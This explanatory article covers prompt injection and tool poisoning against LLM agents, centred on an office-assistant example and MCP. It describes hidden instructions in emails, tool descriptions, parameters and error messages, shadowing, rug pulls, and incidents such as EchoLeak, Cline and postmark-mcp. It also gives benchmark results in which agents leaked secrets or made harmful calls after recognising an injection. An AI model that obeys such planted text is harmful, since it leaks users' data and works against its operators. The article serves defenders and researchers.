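# Prompt injection and tool poisoning in AI agents, and the runtime filters that screen for them

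## Agents, external tools and the text they read

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of instructions from the company that runs the software or the person using it. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are LLMs that can take actions such as opening emails, browsing web pages, searching files and sending messages. Much of the text they process comes from strangers. Tool poisoning is a variant in which the attacker puts the instructions in the description of a tool that the agent can use. Companies defend against both partly with runtime filters, such as Google's Model Armor. These are separate programs that check text on its way into or out of a model or tool. Vendors often sell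 these filters as "guardrails".

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, kept prompt injection first in its 2026 list for LLM applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Leaks of sensitive information came second, and "excessive agency", roughly a model having more power to act than its task needs, came third. A single attack on an agent can easily involve all three.

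### From predicting text to using tools

An LLM predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more rounds. Developers also train models on examples of requests with good answers, so that the most likely continuation of an instruction is text that carries it out.

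That extra training does not change the underlying mechanism. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token.

A model's context is the text it has available when it produces its next output. In a plain chatbot, the context contains standing instructions from the operator (the company running the service), which users normally don't see, followed by the conversation so far. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. Anything in the context can affect the output, whoever put it there. Because the model picks tokens with some randomness, the same context can produce different outputs, so an injected instruction may work on one run and fail on the next.

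An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after avoiding the word for years because everyone meant something different by it. The model requests an action, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. The goal usually comes from a user, but it can come from another LLM that has delegated part of a larger job.

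Take an office assistant that a company gives to its staff. It has three tools: it can read an employee's mail, search the company's files, and send mail from the employee's account. An employee named Maya asks it to find the latest quote from a supplier, Harlow, compare it with last year's contract and mail the difference to her colleague Tom. The loop might run like this:

1. The harness assembles the context from the operator's standing instructions, the definitions of the three tools and Maya's request. The model's output is a tool call, a structured request to search her mail for "Harlow quote".
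2. The harness runs the search and appends the text of the matching emails to the context. On its second run the model produces another call, this time to search the company's files for the contract.
3. The contract joins the context too. The model now has both prices and outputs a call to send mail, with Tom's address and a short message.
4. The harness sends the message and adds a confirmation. The model writes a plain answer to Maya with no tool call in it, and the loop stops.

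The model only produces text. Ordinary software accepts that text as a request and sends the email, so other software can intervene between the model's output and its effect.

At least in a task this short, everything from earlier steps stays in the context. Willison describes those steps as the agent's short-term memory, and the loop would be useless without it. But this means Harlow's email, which arrived in step 2, is still in the context in step 3, when the model fills in the recipient's address. A sentence in that email could therefore influence an action that has nothing to do with reading mail.

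Maya's assistant sends mail without asking her first. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* calls this agent-only operation and contrasts it with a mode in which a person must approve each action first. Approval lowers the risk, but people who trust the agent too much may approve a harmful action without checking it.

The choice of three tools is deliberate. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Maya's assistant has all three, and it's hard to see how it could do its job without them.

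### One exchange under the Model Context Protocol

The assistant's developers increasingly connect it to mail systems and file stores through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), instead of writing each connection themselves. MCP is an open standard by which agents discover and call tools that external programs offer. It dates from November 2024 (PPC Land, *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, 2026), and its current version came out on 28 July 2026. That day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits above 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. The figure includes automated downloads, so the number of people using the kits is much smaller, but MCP is clearly in wide use.

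The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the AI application, here the office assistant. A server offers tools and may run on Maya's own machine or on another company's. The host contains one client for each server, which handles the connection.

An exchange begins when a client sends its server a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with a definition of each tool. For the tool that sends mail, a bare-bones definition could look like this:

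```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Sends an email from the employee's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Address of the recipient" },
      "body": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the message" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The host gathers the tool definitions from all its servers and makes them available to the model, typically by placing them in the context. Each tool's description is ordinary prose written by whoever runs the server, and the model relies on it to tell what the tool does and when to use it. If the mail tool and the file-search tool come from different companies, their descriptions still end up in the same context.

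When the model outputs a call, the host intercepts it, works out which server owns the tool and has the client send a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and its arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "tom@example.com",
    "body": "Harlow's new quote is 4% above last year's price."
  }
}
```

Software can check these arguments against the `inputSchema`. This catches a missing address or a number where text belongs, but not a stranger's address in place of Tom's, because this schema accepts any string.

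The server then returns a result, which may contain text, images, audio or links to files, and the host adds it to the conversation. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means that the request was well formed but the tool could not do the job, perhaps because a date was in the past. This second kind comes back as a normal result with the field `isError` set to true and a message explaining the problem. Clients should pass that message to the model so that it can correct the request and try again, which means that error messages also add outside text to the context.

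The list of tools can change while the agent is in use. A server can notify subscribed clients of changes, and they normally fetch the list again. Google Cloud warns that even a trusted server can add tools silently, giving an agent a new ability without anyone's approval.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification addresses some of the danger. It recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs", and advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model. It doesn't specify how a program should recognise an email that is unsafe to pass on, so developers have to work that out themselves or buy a filter from a vendor that claims to have done so.

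### Who wrote the text in the context

By the time Maya's assistant writes to Tom, its context contains text from quite a few authors.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The operator | The harness puts them in at the start |
| The request | Maya | She types it |
| Tool definitions | The developers of each MCP server | The servers return them after `tools/list` |
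| Tool calls | The model | Earlier rounds of the loop |
| Emails | Anyone who has Maya's address | The mail tool returns them |
| Company files | Colleagues, but also suppliers, customers and job applicants | The search tool returns them |
| Error messages | Usually the developers of the server | A failed call returns them |

Only the operator and Maya have the authority to instruct the assistant. It should use an email or a contract as information for its answer, but not follow instructions in the text. Tool definitions are an awkward case because the assistant has to follow some of their guidance to use the tools.

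The model does not receive this table. Willison writes that everything is eventually "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Some labelling survives this process. A host can mark where a tool's result begins and ends, and MCP lets a server attach notes on a result's intended audience, priority and last modification time. These standard notes do not include the author's identity. An email's text often includes a "From" line, but that line is just more text, and a model may not give it the weight a careful person would.

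### Four attacks, and who attacks whom

**Direct prompt injection** is an attack on the operator by the user, who types text that makes the model follow the user's instructions instead of the operator's. In September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to produce absurd and threatening replies under the company's name. At Maya's company, an employee could coax the assistant into revealing its standing instructions. That may embarrass the operator, but the employee has less to gain than an outsider would, because she can already open her own mail.

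**Indirect prompt injection** comes from a third party who may have no access to the application. The attacker writes something that the agent will later process for someone else, who is usually the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system recommends an interview. For Maya's assistant, the obvious route is an email, since anyone can send her one.

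**Tool poisoning** is indirect injection through a tool definition. The attacker is whoever controls the text of that definition, typically the developer of a malicious server. The victim is the user whose agent connects to the server, and they can be harmed without opening a suspicious message. The term comes from the security company Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which points out that the model gets the full description while users typically see a simplified version.

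A **jailbreak** is a user's attempt to make a model break the safety rules its developer trained into it, for example by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. It doesn't require a third party, and it works just as well on a model outside any application.

Willison has argued for years that jailbreaks and prompt injection are different problems. In a passage reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he says prompt injection can occur only when an application combines trusted and untrusted text. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection because they think a chatbot that recites a napalm recipe embarrasses its maker, not them.

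Others have not adopted his usage. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This grouping has some logic, because both attacks work through carefully worded input and one message can do both. But it causes trouble for anyone buying a filter, because a product sold as "prompt injection protection" might be good at spotting users who want forbidden content and poor at spotting a sentence planted in an otherwise ordinary email from a supplier.

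### Where the terms came from

Several people discovered prompt injection within a few months of each other in 2022, and it is somewhat unclear who deserves credit. The AI security company Preamble found the weakness in classification tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 model and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble did not disclose it publicly until 22 September, when it published the correspondence in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

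On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, given a sentence to translate, followed an instruction inside the sentence instead. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In August 2025, Willison credited the term to another Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had asked about "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022.

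In all these early cases the attacker wrote directly to the model, or to a bot that answered anyone. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker could instead reach the model through an innocent user's session. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and documents for their models, so an attacker could plant text where an application was likely to find it. They named this indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built themselves. They also described, as a future possibility, an attack on a personal assistant that could read emails, access personal data and send emails, a case very close to Maya's. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where injected instructions could be used to steal data.

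## How instructions in emails, web pages and files take over an agent

Suppose one of Harlow's competitors wants to know what Maya's company pays for its supplies. He has no password and no access to the office assistant, but he can get text into the assistant's context by emailing Maya.

### One email, from arrival to theft

The competitor sends Maya a dull sales email with "Harlow quote" in the subject line, so that a search for those words will find it. In a passage addressed to the assistant, he poses as her company's finance department, asks for a copy of the Harlow contract to be sent to an outside address, and says there is no need to tell Maya.

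Maya could open the email and still miss the passage. A sender can make text the same colour as the background, so a person sees blank space while a program still extracts the words. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 look at what criminals sell each other on closed forums, includes screenshots of a tool that generates emails like this.

Maya's assistant does nothing when the email arrives. The next morning, she again asks it to compare Harlow's quote with last year's contract.

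1. The model outputs a call to search her mail for "Harlow quote". The search returns two emails, Harlow's and the competitor's, and the harness adds both to the context.
2. The model outputs a call to fetch the contract. Maya's request needs the contract anyway, so up to this point the run looks exactly like an honest one.
3. With the contract in its context, the model treats the competitor's passage as an instruction. It outputs a call to `send_mail` with his address in one field and the text of the contract in the other. Both fields contain strings, as the schema requires, and the harness sends the message.
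4. The model then goes back to Maya's task. It outputs a second email, to Tom, and a correct answer for Maya that leaves out the first one.

The assistant fetched a file that Maya is allowed to read and sent it from an account she lets it use, so the competitor never accessed the company's systems directly. David C compares this kind of attack to an old security flaw, the "confused deputy", in which an outsider gets a more privileged program to act on the outsider's behalf. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and suggests judging the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For Maya, that means imagining a stranger who can read her mail, search the company's files and write to anyone in her name.

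The attack can fail at several points. The search might not return the competitor's email, or the model might treat the passage as part of the sales pitch. Models vary a lot in how often they do that. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so he recommends logging failed tool calls as a possible early sign of an attack. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and a failed attempt may leave only an odd message in Maya's inbox.

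Web pages and files work the same way, except that the attacker may not know whose agent will read them. Instructions can also arrive in calendar invitations, and Proofpoint found a tool that puts them in a meeting's agenda. The victim doesn't have to accept the meeting, because the calendar program adds it automatically and an assistant that summarises the day's appointments will read it. Some attacks may not need a request from the user, according to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). For example, an assistant that sorts incoming mail in the background would read the competitor's email without Maya asking for anything.

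### The three conditions for data theft

The competitor got the contract because the assistant met all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta": it had access to private data, it read untrusted content, and it could send information out. Removing any one of these should prevent the theft, but some other harms would still be possible, and which ones would depend on what Maya's company removed.

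**Without private data**, the assistant has nothing worth stealing. A stranger could still use it to send email from Maya's account, and Tom is more likely to trust a payment request that appears to come from her. This version of the assistant also can't do its job, which requires her inbox and the company's contracts.

**Without untrusted content**, an outsider can't get an instruction to the model, so removing this condition prevents much more than theft. It's also the hardest condition to remove. The company would have to block all outside mail, including Harlow's quote, and check its own files, many of which came from suppliers and job applicants. It would also have to get the definitions of the assistant's tools from someone trustworthy.

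**Without a way to send data out**, the contract stays inside the company, but the competitor can still do damage. If the assistant has a tool that deletes or edits files, he can try to get it to delete or change them. Even an assistant with no tools except search can give Maya a corrupted summary. It might report that Harlow's price has gone up by 40% when the real figure is 4%, and Maya might then drop the supplier herself.

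Some ways for an assistant to leak data are easy to overlook. Even without `send_mail`, an assistant that can load images from the web can put stolen text into an image's address, and whoever runs that server sees every address requested from it. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to leak data, and even a link that the assistant shows to the user, who might click on it.

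Vendors nevertheless tend to work on this third condition. Willison writes that they promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This works when one company controls the whole product. But a user who connects a mail tool from one company and a web tool from another can recreate all three conditions, and neither company can prevent it.

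### Injections that outlast the session

In a simple agent, the context disappears when the session ends, and the competitor's instruction disappears with it until another search turns up his email. But many assistants also have a memory where they can save notes, such as a user's preference for prices in euros, and the harness adds these notes to the context at the start of each new session. If an injected passage gets the model to save a note, that note will come back every time, even after Maya has deleted the email. It will be stored with her real preferences, and nothing will show that it came from a stranger. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory as one of four attacks on agents that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

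An attack on a coding agent can persist through the agent's configuration files. A coding agent typically reads a file of project instructions when it starts, and a settings file may determine which actions it can take without asking. An agent with permission to edit the project's files may be able to edit these too. A single malicious edit would then affect every later session and, if developers share the file, their colleagues' agents as well. Cleaning up requires checking everything the agent could have written to, as well as deleting the original message.

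### EchoLeak, GitHub and Cline

#### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The closest real case to Maya's is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how an outsider could steal data with a single crafted email. They call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. It got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a classifier built to detect injected prompts.

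EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers send stolen data out inside a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, recognised it as an extended version of an attack that had already worked on a dozen other products, in which data is stolen when the user clicks a link. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public in June. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

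#### The GitHub MCP server

Microsoft could repair EchoLeak because it ran the whole product, but the next case, which involved GitHub, was harder to fix. GitHub is a site where developers store code in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets agents work with them. Anyone can file an "issue", usually a bug report, on a typical public repository. On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how an attacker could use an issue to take over an agent that reads it.

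The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones, and planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it on the public one in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Anyone could then read the owner's salary, the name of a private project and a plan to move to South America.

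The app they used, Claude Desktop, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A similar setting made one of the July 2026 flaws worse. The security firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge the mouse click that starts a built-in task in Claude for Chrome, and so get Claude to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin reports that Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking". The attack used a fake click and no planted text, so it wasn't prompt injection, but the user's approval would have been a safeguard in both cases.

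Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because the server's code worked as intended. The problem came from giving one agent access to strangers' text and private code at the same time. Invariant recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session. It also reported that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack, but it didn't name them and sells a competing product.

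GitHub has since made the attack harder. In August 2025, it introduced a check for passwords and other credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This wouldn't have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because a salary isn't a credential. In December, GitHub announced that the server now removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025). GitHub also added an optional "Lockdown mode", which withholds text written by people who don't have permission to change a public repository.

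Lockdown mode comes closest to removing the untrusted content. But projects keep public issue lists so that strangers can report bugs, and an agent in this mode can't read what those strangers wrote.

#### The Cline release

Someone outside the research community did cause harm in the case of Cline, a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025 the company set up Claude to read and sort new issues on Cline's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that any GitHub user could open an issue, and that Claude could run commands on the machine that handled the issue.

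The sorting system had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. That job had the credentials to publish software. An attacker who took over the sorting system could plant files in the shared store for the release job to load.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found this vulnerability and reported it on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he went public on 9 February, then removed the vulnerable system within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

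LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reported roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of affected machines is probably lower, since automated systems also download packages and some people download them twice. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no evidence of leaked data. Still, the downloads came with an agent that nobody had asked for and that had full access to the machine.

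It's less certain how the attacker got the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a more cautious account, in which an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the injection flaw. If the break-in did start with the issue title, the attacker got from a line of text to a software release even though the agent had no tool for sending email.

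### Real attacks in 2026

Cline is unusual because most of what the public knows about prompt injection comes from researchers who attacked their own accounts and told the vendor. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025, covering ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and others. These demonstrations prove that an attack was possible, but not that criminals were using it.

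#### Attempts on the public web

The best evidence so far on how common injections are comes from scans of the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) describes a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. The researchers checked the matches, partly by hand, to weed out tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400.

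Most of these injections don't appear to be attempts to steal anything. Website operators had placed about 80% of the archive's injections on their own sites. In the combined collection, the most common type tells a visiting model to return random numbers, and thousands of others are meant to protect a site's content or identify bots. About 1,500 are meant to improve someone's reputation. Only 1.8% of the archive's injections were in comments and other user posts, where a stranger would have to place an injection on someone else's site. In tests on 13 models, no more than 8% of injections worked, and the highest rate was with smaller models reading plain text.

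A search for known phrases will miss attacks that are worded differently, so these counts are a minimum. The archive also contains no private email, where Maya's assistant is most exposed.

Google ran a similar scan and published the results in April 2026. Gemini sorted the matches and people checked them. The scan found many pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and text meant to keep agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the files on a user's machine. Google thought these were mostly individuals experimenting, and saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of matches it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base.

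#### Attempts with money behind them

Some people clearly hope to profit from prompt injection. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of an injection aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Scammers had hidden instructions in a web page to get the system to approve the page. In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

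That same month Proofpoint found criminals selling tools that generate injected emails, PDFs, invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. It's unclear how well the tools work. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the injected text in one PDF because of where the tool had put it.

In early December, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool was answering some of his AI agent's requests with instructions instead of data. The instructions told the agent to send back his login name, his computer's public IP address, the agent's own instructions and a list of its tools. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop.

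The text arrived as an error response, so an agent would normally read it. It also appears to have come from Alibaba's real servers, so checking the sender's identity would not have helped. The developer didn't supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

#### Confirmed losses

Confirmed losses are much rarer than attempts. Cline's unauthorised release is the clearest public case, though the account of prompt injection's role in it relies partly on reconstruction by outsiders. The reports on advertising review and cryptocurrency payments show what the attackers wanted, but not that they got it.

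Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well. That is plausible, but successful thefts may also go unnoticed. If the competitor got his contract, the company's logs would show Maya's assistant searching for a file about Harlow and sending an email, both of which she had asked it to do that morning.

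## How a tool's own description can mislead an agent

The competitor's email could affect the agent only after a search returned it, but a tool definition is typically in the context before Maya types anything. MCP calls for the user's consent before a tool runs, but the model has already processed the tool's description by then. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls this problem "line jumping".

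Suppose Harlow quotes its prices in dollars, and Maya's company connects the assistant to a free currency converter from a developer nobody there knows. The converter's description is now in the model's context during every task, including those that don't involve money. If the developer has added an instruction about outgoing mail to it, the model may follow that instruction the next time Maya writes to Tom, even if the assistant never calls the converter.

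A tool's description also carries more authority than an email because the model has to follow its legitimate instructions, such as how to format a date or which tool to run first. A request to forward a contract can pass for another of the tool's requirements, though it would look odd in a sales email.

Users often can't check whether a tool's description is misleading the agent. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven applications that use MCP in November 2025. Some showed tool descriptions during setup but not while the agent was working. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed the parameters of each call for approval, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values.

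### Instructions in descriptions and parameters

When Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in April 2025, its main example was a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also included instructions for the model to read two private files and pass their contents along in an extra parameter. The files were the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which often include credentials, and an SSH key, which can give access to other machines.

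The researchers connected this tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, and asked it for a sum. The agent read both files and sent them to the researchers' server. Cursor asked for confirmation first, but its dialog didn't show the key, even when expanded.

An attacker can also put the instruction in other parts of a tool's definition. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tried four of them, again with Cursor. Cursor rejected the definition as invalid when the instruction was in the field for a parameter's data type. An instruction in the list of required parameters influenced the model, but Cursor blocked the resulting call. The attack worked when the instruction was in an extra field that the tool didn't need, and also when it was only in the name of a parameter. These single demonstrations show that checking descriptions alone is not enough, but they don't show how often such attacks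 succeed.

Some poisoned tool definitions can mislead an agent without containing an explicit command. CrowdStrike's *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026) describes usage examples that include an attacker's web address, which a model may copy into a real call. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists descriptions that lead a model to choose the attacker's tool over a legitimate one.

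### Changing how a trusted tool is used

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to another server with the number-adding tool. The number-adding tool's description now included the claim that all email had to go to a different address for technical reasons. Cursor sent every email to that address, even when the user had named another recipient. The change appeared in the agent's log only in the arguments of the call.

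Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing". In Maya's case, the currency converter could redirect her email to Tom even if the company that made the mail tool did nothing wrong. MCP gives each server a separate connection, but as Trail of Bits points out, the servers don't need to communicate directly if the model can relay messages between them.

### Definitions altered after approval

A careful user might read the converter's description, find nothing wrong and approve it, but the developer can change the description afterward. Security researchers call this a "rug pull", and Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated one a week after the original disclosure.

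The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a tool that gave a random fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the researchers' server started, it returned a new description with instructions that changed how the agent should send WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the researchers' phone number.

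The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. It sent the data through the real WhatsApp server, so running the malicious server in an isolated environment wouldn't have prevented the theft. The user had to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen text out of view to the right.

Invariant Labs also stole the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection. This took more work because the researchers had to adapt the text to its surroundings. They suspected that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description.

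Microsoft (2026) describes how a rug pull could affect a finance department. A team connects its agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details, and the manager responsible approves it without a separate security review. Later, a developer at the service changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary users see. The new text directs the agent to include a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices whenever it checks a supplier. An analyst asks a routine question, gets a sensible answer and has no reason to suspect anything. The agent has used only approved tools and data the analyst was allowed to see.

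That scenario is an illustration. Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it doesn't name victims or give figures.

### Instructions in error messages

A tool can have a harmless definition and still return a malicious error. Kosman built a calculator that responded to a normal request with an error message claiming that the tool needed the contents of a private file to continue. The model treated this as a problem to fix. It read the file with a tool from another server and repeated the request with the contents included. The calculator then returned the correct sum.

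The attack exploits the feature that lets a model correct a failed call. In a second version, the error came from an outside weather service that the tool queried, so inspecting the tool's own code would not have revealed the attack.

Kosman classes both as advanced tool poisoning. By the narrower definition they are ordinary indirect injections, because the instruction arrives in a tool's result. The difference affects the choice of defence, since a check on tool definitions does not examine the error message.

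### The fake Postmark package

All these attacks work by misleading the model. A malicious server can also steal data without influencing the model, and the best-known example of this is often misclassified as tool poisoning.

In September 2025 the security company Koi found a malicious npm package called `postmark-mcp`. It let AI assistants send mail through the email service Postmark, which was not involved in the package. According to Postmark, an impostor published 15 versions to build trust, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. Koi traced the backdoor to one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

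If Maya had used this package, her assistant would have called the right tool with Tom's address and the right message, and Tom would have received it. The server's code would then have made the extra copy, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would still have leaked the message. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists the flaw under CWE-506, the standard category for embedded malicious code.

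It's unclear how much email the developer obtained. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which would mean some 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which leaves little time for the package to become part of developers' daily work, as Koi describes. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but copies that people had already installed remained.

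### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Invariant Labs showed that tool poisoning was possible but did not measure how often it worked. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) provided the first large measurement. It covers 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and has 1,348 test cases, each of which pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool definition.

The test cases used three kinds of attack. In the first, the poisoned tool posed as something the user had asked for, such as a clock. In the second, it posed as a background process, such as a security check required before any work with files. In the third, its description changed a parameter of a legitimate tool, such as the recipient of an email.

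The researchers gave each model the server's real definitions plus the poisoned one, sent the request and recorded which tools the model tried to call. They sorted the valid outputs into four groups:

- **Success:** the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.
- **Ignored:** the model did what the user had asked and nothing else.
- **Direct execution:** the model called the poisoned tool itself.
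- **Refused:** the model identified the instruction as suspicious and declined to follow it.

The attack success rate is the first group as a share of all valid outputs. Direct execution counts as a failed attack, even though the description did mislead the model, and it accounted for about 19% of the failures. The researchers judged success from the model's requests and did not check whether any data would have reached an attacker.

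On average, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs across 20 model settings. The rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a parameter succeeded most often, at 46.7%, probably because the model still calls the tool the user wanted and only one detail is wrong.

Models almost never refused. The highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that safety training had taught models to recognise harmful content, whereas these attacks used ordinary actions such as reading a file.

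More capable models were often more susceptible. The researchers attribute this to their being better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning mode. Turning it on raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, and also raised it for the three larger versions. The evidence on size is weaker. The 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than either, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

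### Newer models in 2026

These results are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since released several generations of models. Some newer models are much harder to mislead, but others are not.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) report testing 18 models in July 2026. They ran each model through 45 attack scenarios in 12 setups, which were 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. They also planted a fake secret and set up a server to receive it, to check whether an attack had actually sent anything. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed runs, and the success rate differed greatly between models.

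| Model | Attack success rate, as a share of completed runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The 2,113 attacks counted as successful had different outcomes. In 255, the agent sent the secret to the researchers' server, and in another 487 it contacted the server without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a harmful call, such as opening the file with the secret, but nothing reached the server. A real attacker would probably steal the secret more often, because about half of the successful attacks used dummy tools that couldn't send anything.

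Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

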